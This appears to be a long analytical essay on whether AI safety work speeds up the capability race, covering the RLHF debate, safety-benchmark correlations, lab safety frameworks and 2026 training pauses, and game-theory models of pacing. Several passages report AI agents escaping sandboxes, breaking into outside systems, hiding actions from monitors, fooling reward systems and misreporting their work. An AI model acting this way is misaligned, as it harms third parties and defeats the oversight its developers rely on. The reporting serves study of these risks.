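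Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days of criticism because the model wrote confident nonsense. ChatGPT did too, but OpenAI did not have to withdraw it. The comparison is rough, since the two models had different audiences and Meta had promised more.

But a chatbot may need less safety work to be acceptable to the public than Nielsen's argument suggests. He notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to have few or no safeguards against biological misuse, yet its chatbot reached the top of Apple's American app charts in January 2025. The public seems to object more to chatbots that insult people than to chatbots that lack protection against rare disasters. If so, training a chatbot to be polite makes it marketable, while work on the rarer and worse dangers adds little to sales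 unless a regulator or the developer's own policy requires it before release.

### Would somebody else have done it?

Christiano argued in January 2023 that RLHF had not done much to speed up AI. He said that it was not yet very important to profits, that training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. He also thought that safety research generally contributed only a small part of total AI progress, because few people did it and they were not trying to speed up AI.

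Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, replied that RLHF was about the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's value and starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano answered that the base model had also improved a lot since GPT-3, and that a free and convenient chat window mattered more than RLHF.

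Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka estimated that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano found that plausible and guessed that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed very powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought this money went more directly into building such systems than most AI investment did, and because the rivalry might have made a much bigger difference. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would be at least four to eight weeks.

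All these figures are guesses, but several dates help to check the claims behind them.

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so ChatGPT cannot have caused OpenAI's next big advance. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, and Christiano thought the public would have discovered how good the models were by then at the latest. If he was right, ChatGPT brought the rush of interest forward by at most fifteen weeks. Powerful AI would then arrive less than fifteen weeks sooner, because it depends on more than money. The upper end of Habryka's range therefore looks too high, unless GPT-4 would have caused much less excitement without ChatGPT before it or without RLHF in its own training.

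Microsoft announced a large new investment in OpenAI in January 2023, reportedly worth $10 billion. Newspapers had reported in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, that the two companies were in advanced talks. ChatGPT therefore did not start the deal, though it may have raised the price or sped it up.

The evidence is mixed on whether others would have developed RLHF. In September 2021, Google researchers published a way to train models to follow instructions using examples instead of RLHF, so the general aim was public. By the end of 2022, Anthropic and DeepMind had both trained chatbots with human preferences. Habryka did not count Anthropic as independent, since many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind was not fully independent either, because its researchers had co-written the 2017 paper. There is good evidence that other companies wanted a model that followed instructions,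 but little evidence that any company besides OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was close to building one with RLHF.

OpenAI's own models allow a more direct comparison. The 2022 model text-davinci-002 learned from answers that people rated highly, without a reward model or policy training. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with full RLHF. Christiano called the difference in quality modest, and Habryka thought it mattered most for keeping a chatbot from saying appalling things. The comparison is inconclusive because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions. The older model's quiet reception is also weak evidence about RLHF, because text-davinci-003 came out only two days before ChatGPT, so programmers had hardly had time to try an RLHF model of that quality in any other form.

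In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began insulting and threatening users. Habryka took this as a sign that the best alternative to RLHF did not produce a sellable product. He was relying on another forum member's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and others replied that Microsoft had probably just trained the chatbot badly. Google's LaMDA, for example, did not use RLHF and did not repeat itself as Bing did.

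Christiano seems right about the general demand for such a method, but I doubt his claim that it hardly mattered commercially. He made that claim just as ChatGPT was becoming the most successful AI product so far. Judging a safety project by the size of its team also underestimates its effect. The InstructGPT team was small and used little computing power, but its work changed how people could use a model that had taken far more to train.

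### Does a small early gain grow?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, disputed the idea that work does little harm if others would soon have done it. It argued that markets become efficient only under heavy competition, and that before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the cutting edge, under little commercial pressure. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Players of the text game AI Dungeon knew the trick years before most researchers did. Laboratories then began to train models to reason this way, which made them much more capable.

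This argument fits the period before ChatGPT fairly well. OpenAI described InstructGPT publicly ten months before releasing ChatGPT, and no large competitor released a similar chatbot to the general public in that time. But the argument has since weakened. Several rich companies now compete for the same customers, so by Conjecture's reasoning they should find and copy a useful training method much faster than in 2022.

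Conjecture also argued that AI progress is exponential, so even a small step now has large effects later and could bring disaster much closer. Commenters under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* pointed out a mistake in this argument. Suppose capability doubles every year and a discovery adds 5% to it. Any later level then arrives log₂(1.05) of a year sooner, or about 26 days. The absolute gain in capability keeps growing, but the discovery saves the same 26 days whether it comes ten years or one year before the dangerous level. Conjecture replied that an extra $2 billion growing by 20% a year becomes over $12 billion in ten years. But if all other investment in AI also grows by 20% a year, the extra money's share of the total stays the same.

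One commenter suggested that Conjecture might still be right if growth were faster than exponential. If the growth rate rises in proportion to capability, because better AI speeds up AI research, capability grows without limit as it approaches a definite date. A 5% gain in capability then shortens the time left until that date by about 4.8%. This brings the date forward by about 174 days if it is ten years away but only about 35 days if it is two years away, so early spillover would do far more harm than late spillover.

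The plain exponential seems to fit 2017 to 2022 better, since AI systems did little of the research on their successors. But revenue can create a similar feedback if sales of a better product pay for more chips. A safety technique that improved products could then raise the growth rate for years, and counting only its immediate effect would miss this.

Christiano also argued that if researchers avoid making models useful, they create what he called an overhang. People will underestimate the models for longer, and progress will be slower now but more abrupt later. Conjecture answered that closing an overhang itself advances capability. That is right, but Christiano did not deny that RLHF speeds up progress in the short run. He claimed that a later slowdown makes up for most of the speedup, and no evidence from the ChatGPT years can show that, because investment has kept growing.

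### Do safety tests measure safety?

If safety and capability usually improve together, test results should show it. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues gave 26 chat models ordinary capability tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and combined each model's results into one capability score. They then checked whether safety tests, scored so that higher meant safer, ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% no relation, and −100% the reverse order.

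| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | does not repeat common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | holds conversations of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | wins users' votes against other models | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups of people equally in decisions | 33% |
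| Three sets of jailbreaks | resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP | lacks knowledge that could help with weapons | −81% to −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 68% with each other. About half of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. A company could raise its scores on these tests by training a larger model, then present the gain in capability as a gain in safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

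The MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena results support the view that alignment, as developers commonly measured it, was close to ordinary product quality. But the study compared different models rather than testing whether adding a safety technique to one model raised its capability. A high correlation can arise simply because capable models do better on every kind of test. So the figures are better evidence that capability improves some safety scores than that safety work improves capability.

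Ren and colleagues describe one line of research that shifted from safety to capability. Scalable oversight began as the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Researchers increasingly used the term for giving a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, which made the model better at mathematics. This is a plausible case of safety research adding capability, but Ren and colleagues do not measure how much it added.

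The negative correlations matter just as much. More capable models were worse at resisting jailbreaks and flattered users more, so developers could not expect larger training runs to solve these problems. The problems need separate work, and the correlations give no sign that this work also makes models more capable.

Two studies from 2026 make it harder to treat "safety" as one thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 tests and found that those for the same capability usually ranked models alike. For tests presented as measuring the same kind of safety, such as refusal or bias, the correlations between rankings were frequently near zero or negative. The tests may still be sound, since a word like "bias" can cover several different problems.

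*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) did something similar for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The typical correlation between its tests was only 0.22. In a summary of 18 models, those with greater general capability tended to be better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages or emails, but worse at refusing harmful tasks. The refusal result reversed when the researchers left out Meta's models, so it is a weak basis for a general rule. Anyone who claims that safety progress speeds up the race should therefore say which kind of safety they mean.

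### Which measures improve the product

The kinds of safety measure differ a good deal in how much capability they are likely to add.

| Measure | Direct effect on the model | How it might still speed up the race |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | often makes it more useful, sometimes at a small cost on tests | better products bring in money |
| Filters and access rules | none, and they may block harmless requests | they can make a release acceptable |
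| Monitoring | little, though records of failures can guide later training | customers may trust agents with more work |
| Containment | little, though a safe test environment can also serve to train agents | developers can try riskier experiments |
| Security of model weights | none | a lead that nobody can steal is worth more investment |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Protecting them can also slow the race, because it keeps competitors from copying a model instead of training their own. The entries in the right-hand column depend on how people respond to each measure. With filters, monitoring and containment, they will often release the existing model more widely or give it more permissions. This directly changes how much is deployed, but it affects capability only through the extra money and competition. Alignment training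 is the only measure in the table that regularly improves the product itself.

Even so, alignment research covers more than RLHF. A method for detecting that a model is hiding its intentions may not improve its answers to ordinary questions, but a method for getting correct answers where human experts cannot easily check them would be valuable to customers. Christiano recommended both kinds of work, and the objection that safety research adds capability is much stronger against the second.

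Some safety research openly aims to improve performance. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on the technical safety of very advanced AI, for example, includes the aim of reducing the performance lost by choosing a safe design. Such research can raise the frontier if the leading developer was already using the safe design, but otherwise leaves it where it was. Suppose an unsafe design scores 100 on some test and a safe one scores 80, and research raises the safe design to 95. If every developer had chosen the safe design, the best system improves from 80 to 95. If at least one was using the unsafe design, the best system still scores 100, but developers using the safe design are now 15 points closer, and the leader may hurry as a result. The leader might also switch to the safe design, since it would now give up only five points instead of 20.

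## What laboratories did with safety measures, 2023 to 2026

A laboratory with a better safeguard can use it to release more, train faster, or run less risk. Since 2023 the leading companies have published rules for making this choice, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training for safety reasons. What these companies have done is better evidence than a model of how they might behave, though most of what outsiders know about it comes from the companies themselves.

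### If-then rules

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework later that year. Under both, if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, the company must have a matching level of safeguards before it goes further. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

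For releases, such a rule amounts to

release date = the later of (date the model is ready, date the safeguard is ready).

Suppose a company's rule bars it from releasing a model until a safeguard is ready. If the model is ready on 1 March and the safeguard on 1 June, the rule delays the release by three months. If the safety team finishes a month early, the model comes out a month early. If the team finishes in February, the rule causes no delay, and further safety progress does not change the date. People can disagree about whether safety speeds up releases because some compare this company with one that has the rule but no safeguard, which would have to wait longer, and others compare it with one that has no rule, which could release sooner.

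How fast capabilities advance depends on whether a safety rule covers training as well as releases. If the rule covers only releases, a laboratory can train its next model while a finished one waits for its safeguard. For its highest level of danger, called Critical, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development too.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cyber attacks. It promised to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier laboratory had made such a commitment over cyber concerns before. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its new safeguards sufficient. It began releasing the model two days later, about four weeks after the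 first announcement. The episode shows that the rule can delay work, but it doesn't show how strict the rule is, because OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards itself.

Having a safeguard ready can also save a company from waiting for test results. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold for its next level of protection, but it applied that protection anyway.

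### Who gets which version

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model with two levels of safeguards. It did the same on 1 September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and released another pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. The restricted Mythos 5 runs without cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Anthropic has begun to ask more of people who use its models with fewer filters. Organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards are supposed to cut the models off from the internet by default, state the limits of the exercise in every prompt and monitor each run in real time. Anthropic was preparing similar practices for its Mythos 5 partners. Customers who use the filtered model don't have these duties. These precautions partly replace the missing filters, and they limit access to organisations that can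 carry them out.

The filters have also reached cheaper models. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released on 28 September, was the first of Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet models to have cyber safeguards previously used on stronger models, because its cyber abilities had come close to theirs. In *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) reported that the price stayed the same and that Anthropic claimed the model was at least 30% faster. Sonnet 5.5 was not Anthropic's best model, so the safeguards affected how many people could use strong capabilities and did not advance the frontier.

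OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Astra refuses requests more often when they come from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. In OpenAI's own tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

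OpenAI warned that its monitors might also stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cyber security. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. The safeguards limited what each user could do with the model but, under OpenAI's rule, allowed the company to offer it to many more users.

In both companies' releases, the safety measures immediately affected how much was deployed, because the models already existed. Neither company has published figures showing whether the income from deployment paid for a larger or earlier training run.

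### OpenAI stops training twice

In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL), which trains models by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August.

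OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains what the company wanted before going on:

- Security. Programs that run code written by a model need stronger isolation, and a single break-in must not open a route to the internet.
- Monitoring. Automatic monitors check all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
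- Alignment. Smaller training runs have to provide more evidence that the model behaves as intended before the largest run can start.

OpenAI gave no minimum score for the alignment evidence. It reported restarting the large run after putting the new requirements in place, but an outsider could not tell whether the model had passed or the company had become more confident for other reasons.

The monitoring may slow research more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work being monitored. With a fixed supply of chips, a laboratory that monitored all its work could do 1/1.2 as much, a loss of about 17%. If it monitored only half of its work, the loss would be about 9%. A two-week pause is about 4% of a year. The comparison assumes that all the chips would otherwise have gone to capability research and that the laboratory does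 not buy more.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause. She argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards and does not require a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that OpenAI and Anthropic might not keep taking that time, partly because of market pressure.

OpenAI soon paused again, after a research model used a configuration error on 20 September to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws. It resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training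 after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In November it published measures that included a rule that frontier training environments must be isolated from the internet, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

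During the September pause OpenAI also abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had become worse at reporting truthfully what it had done and at staying within the task the user had authorised. On 1 September OpenAI had described the original Astra as its most aligned model so far. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol without its production safeguards had gone after forbidden targets 56% of the time, while the original Astra had never done so. GPT-6.1 Astra's results suggest that later versions of a model may not behave as well as an earlier one did.

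Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra certainly reduced deployment, because customers did not get a model that OpenAI had already trained. Its effect on the pace of the capability race is less clear. OpenAI could still learn from the model, but it may have had to repeat some of the training to correct the faults.

### Anthropic's frozen training tasks

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside evaluations. A few days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for a shorter time, internal cyber evaluations. For several weeks it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning (RL) environments, the simulated settings in which models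 learn by doing tasks. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, though some environments were still awaiting human review.

Anthropic had also interrupted its development work before these incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to fool its reward system. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month because it was producing new environments faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and returned those to use only after repairing them. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. Some researchers also left pretraining or RL temporarily to work on safeguards, which reduced capability work more directly than moving product engineers did.

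The repairs may also have helped capability. A task that a model can pass only by cheating wastes computing power and teaches the model little about the intended skill, so removing such tasks could make training more efficient. If it did, the freeze slowed Anthropic for a month and sped it up afterwards. Anthropic has given no figures for either effect.

To test how flawed training tasks affect safety, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the original model and several public Claude models did not go as far. This is good evidence that the quality of training tasks matters to safety, though it comes from the company that made the tasks.

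### Delays announced in November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further than the summer's measures. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and the essay appeared on 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. He announced several delays that affect different things:

| Measure | Terms | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Later pretraining of the next model | at least six weeks, from November to January | pace |
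| Hold on general release of new frontier models | until filters against misuse improve | deployed amount |
| Limits on internal use of one frontier model | during further testing and work on monitoring | both |
| Wait before new models help with capability research | 14 days for each new frontier model | pace |

Press reports did not always distinguish delays in releasing models from delays in training them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six weeks as a delay to the latest model's release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguished the hold on releases from the later start of pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model most of its abilities.

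Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei considered the six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often a few months apart. Anthropic is using the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and to better protect its model weights. But it continued smaller-scale research, which will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

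The 14-day wait limits how much a new model can help build its successor. Ten weeks passed between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. At that rate, Anthropic's capability researchers would be without its newest model for a fifth of the time. They would probably lose much less than a fifth of their progress, since they could still use the previous model. Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify.

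techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. That is a serious weakness in the evidence. The same post, however, points to a stronger source. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed that the company was delaying pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights. It also warned investors that safety measures could slow capability gains relative to competitors. A company risks legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus, so even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something.

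Others thought the measures too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Six weeks does little toward that aim, although losing that time still matters to a company trying to stay ahead by a few months.

The gap between what laboratories have and what they sell may be growing. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and a debate over whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Unnamed employees may exaggerate, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both published mathematical proofs from unreleased models, which gives some support to the claim that these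 models are more powerful. If the companies stopped releasing their best models, deployment outside the companies would no longer track capability. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### Rules about competitors

A company can also respond to its rivals by weakening its own safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that at least six frameworks compared a model's risk with what others had already released, explicitly or by implication:

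| Company | Wording as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | could lower its safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones, provided that this does not meaningfully raise overall risk |
| Google DeepMind | may adjust security if public models with similar capabilities have weaker security |
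| Meta | counts a model as critical only if a threat would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | considers what a model adds to tools and information already available |
| Amazon | considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

Two of the clauses have further conditions. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI would have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

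The reasoning behind such clauses is that a strict safeguard does little good if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply this reasoning reliably. A company would have to know what a rival's model can do and how well the rival's safeguards work, but it may have trouble measuring both even for its own models. Criminals may also not know about the model with weaker safeguards, or may find it hard to switch.

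The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second careless company exposes more people to such advice. If each inadequately controlled model has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance of at least one escape is about 2% with two models (1 − 0.99²) and nearly 6% with six, though each company could truthfully describe its own contribution as small.

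Before October 2024, Anthropic's policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The spread of broader clauses shows that companies were thinking about competition when they wrote their safety rules. But Williams and colleagues analyse the wording of the clauses, not cases in which a company used one. The clauses would also apply only when a rival's safeguards are weak. A company would then probably release a model with fewer restrictions, and the first effect would be on how much is deployed. If anything, a company that keeps its safeguards strong gives others less of an excuse to relax theirs.

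In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company also began publishing a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It promised a report on risks every three to six months.

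Anthropic then paused some of its training in the summer and delayed its next model in the autumn, although it had already weakened its promise to do so, which suggests that a written commitment is an imperfect guide to what a company will do. Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months. Waiting is easier for a company with such a lead, so the new policy will face a harder test if Anthropic has to make a similar choice while it is behind.

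### Race talk and shared rules

Fear of a rival can weaken safety even if the rival does nothing. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations use talk of an arms race with China to justify lower safety standards, especially for military systems. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during a real arms race. Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought technical experts should estimate risks and let democratic institutions decide which are acceptable. Khlaaf and West accuse today's AI developers of both estimating the risks and deciding which are acceptable.

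Their criticism applies fairly well to the if-then policies, because the companies choose both the thresholds and the tests. It explains 2026 less well, when OpenAI and Anthropic gave up a good deal to raise some of their standards while still worrying about competitors. The harm they describe is mainly the early use of unreliable AI in weapons and critical infrastructure, which is faster deployment and can happen without any improvement in the best model.

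Amodei believes competition can also raise standards. In his "race to the top", Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits cite it when they turn down other companies, and those companies then copy it. He reports that this works "almost without fail", but he is judging his own strategy. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A safety measure that helps a laboratory recruit or sell could therefore both spread good practice and intensify competition over capability.

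In a small but better-documented case from the summer of 2026, one laboratory's safety disclosure led a rival to do more safety work. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked its own evaluations and found its three incidents. Both companies identified their RL environments as part of the problem, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had built a monitoring tool similar to OpenAI's.

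On 29 September, President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit, in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Anthropic had already promised embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with employee-like access, and Amodei has credited the Accord with advocating similar steps.

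These terms cover how companies supervise themselves and do not limit how fast they may train. Shared precautions could reduce the fear that a careful company will fall behind, but only if each company believes the others are complying. Outside auditors might provide that assurance if they were free to report what they found.

### What the capability trend can reveal

If safety measures had greatly changed the pace of progress, the capability trend might show a bend. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rate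 of about 16 points a year. Progress on this index was therefore steady after April 2024, with no sign of a sharp slowdown or surge.

The pauses were probably too short to show up in the index anyway. At 15 points a year, OpenAI's two pauses, 25 days in total, correspond to about one point, and Anthropic's six weeks to under two, while one new model can add several. The pauses also came too late to show up, since the index tests models that are already out, and pauses in late 2026 mostly affect models due in 2027.

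A longer series would help with the timing, but a steady line would still be compatible with very different effects:

| Points a year without safety measures | Effect of the measures | Points a year observed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | none | 15 |
| 20 | slow progress by 5 | 15 |
| 12 | speed progress up by 3 | 15 |

Companies also bought more computing power and used AI more in their own research, which should have sped up progress. Safety work may have slowed progress by a similar amount, or the extra resources may have been needed just to maintain the old rate as improvements became harder to find.

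In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei claimed that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Epoch's index does not show so large an acceleration. He may have been exaggerating, or he may have been looking at unreleased models that Epoch could not test. Comparing the laboratories' original training schedules with the dates they actually trained their models would be more useful than either his claim or the index. The embedded evaluators could do this if the companies gave them the schedules before the delays began.

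## Models of 2026: does faster safety progress speed or slow the race?

The laboratories' conduct does not settle how safety measures affect the pace of the capability race. Economists have used theory to ask what profit-seeking laboratories would do if safety research advanced faster. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 seem to conflict. In one, faster safety progress helps rivals slow down together, while in the other it usually makes them race harder.

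### Keeping to the safety threshold

After Dario Amodei called for pacing in September, Fudenberg and Koh asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) when two firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change its speed at any time. A year at full speed adds one unit to a firm's capability. Safety research, which neither firm controls, raises a safety threshold by g units a year, where g is between 0 and 1.

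A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits becomes possible when the more capable firm passes the threshold. The hazard is the risk of this disaster per unit of time, so a hazard of 0.05 a year means about a 5% chance of disaster within a year. A pause does not remove this risk at once, because the system that passed the threshold stays in use while safety research catches up.

Until a disaster happens, a firm earns profit at the rate

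exp(αA − βB)

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. α (alpha) is how strongly its own progress raises its profit, and β (beta) is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose the firms start level at the threshold, and the hazard above it is always λ (lambda). If both race at full speed, their profits grow at the rate α − β, but they live with the hazard. If both pace, they advance at speed g and stay exactly on the threshold. Their profits then grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but there is no danger. Pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together if

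λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth that firms give up by pacing. If α − β is 0.2, the hazard has to be at least 0.10 when g is 0.5, but only 0.04 when g is 0.8. When safety progress is faster, firms that stay safe can grow faster, so they give up less growth by pacing.

This only compares what the firms earn when both do the same thing, but each firm decides alone. A pair of plans is an equilibrium if neither firm can do better by changing only its own. Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing becomes an equilibrium at the cutoff above, but racing also remains one until the hazard exceeds a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. When both firms slow down, each loses α(1 − g) of growth from its own slower progress but gets back β(1 − g) because its rival is slower too. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses the full α(1 − g).

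Between the two cutoffs, either pacing or racing can last, because each firm will do whatever it expects its rival to do. The table shows an example with invented numbers: α = 0.5, β = 0.3, a hazard of 0.05 and a discount rate of 30% a year. The values of pacing and racing are in years of starting profit.

| Safety speed g | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Equilibrium | Speed of the best system |
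|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 6.7 | racing | 1 |
| 0.8 | 7.1 | 6.7 | either | 0.8 or 1 |
| 0.95 | 9.1 | 6.7 | pacing | 0.95 |

In this model, faster safety progress can slow two racing firms at first and speed them up later. It can lead them to start pacing, which cuts the speed of the best system from 1 to 0.8. Once they are pacing, further safety progress lets them go faster again, up to 0.95.

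Racing disappears from the bottom row because the hazard jumps to 0.05 as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the threshold. Racing can then survive however close g comes to 1, because racing firms move away from the threshold so slowly that the hazard stays small for years. With the values above, their formulas imply that racing always survives if each unit of distance adds no more than 0.05 a year to the hazard. They prove that in every version faster safety progress never makes pacing harder to sustain, but it does not guarantee that firms will pace.

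### Starting too far ahead, or out of sight

Firms that have already passed the threshold face a harder choice, because pausing means living with the hazard and forgoing growth until safety research catches up. In the example with g = 0.8, two equally advanced firms would wait only if catching up took less than about four months. Otherwise they would race forever, even under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing plan. With g = 0.95, they would wait up to about 17 months. If today's systems are already far beyond what researchers know how to make safe, a small improvement in safety research may not change how fast any firm moves.

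Secrecy is another obstacle to pacing. Suppose each firm learns of its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a new model, some time after building it. During this lag, a firm can race in secret while its rival keeps pacing, and build a lead that the rival cannot win back. With g = 0.8 in the example, pacing can last only if the lag is about 15 months or less. When the hazard is above the higher cutoff, pacing can last however long the lag is, because even a lone leader would rather be safe.

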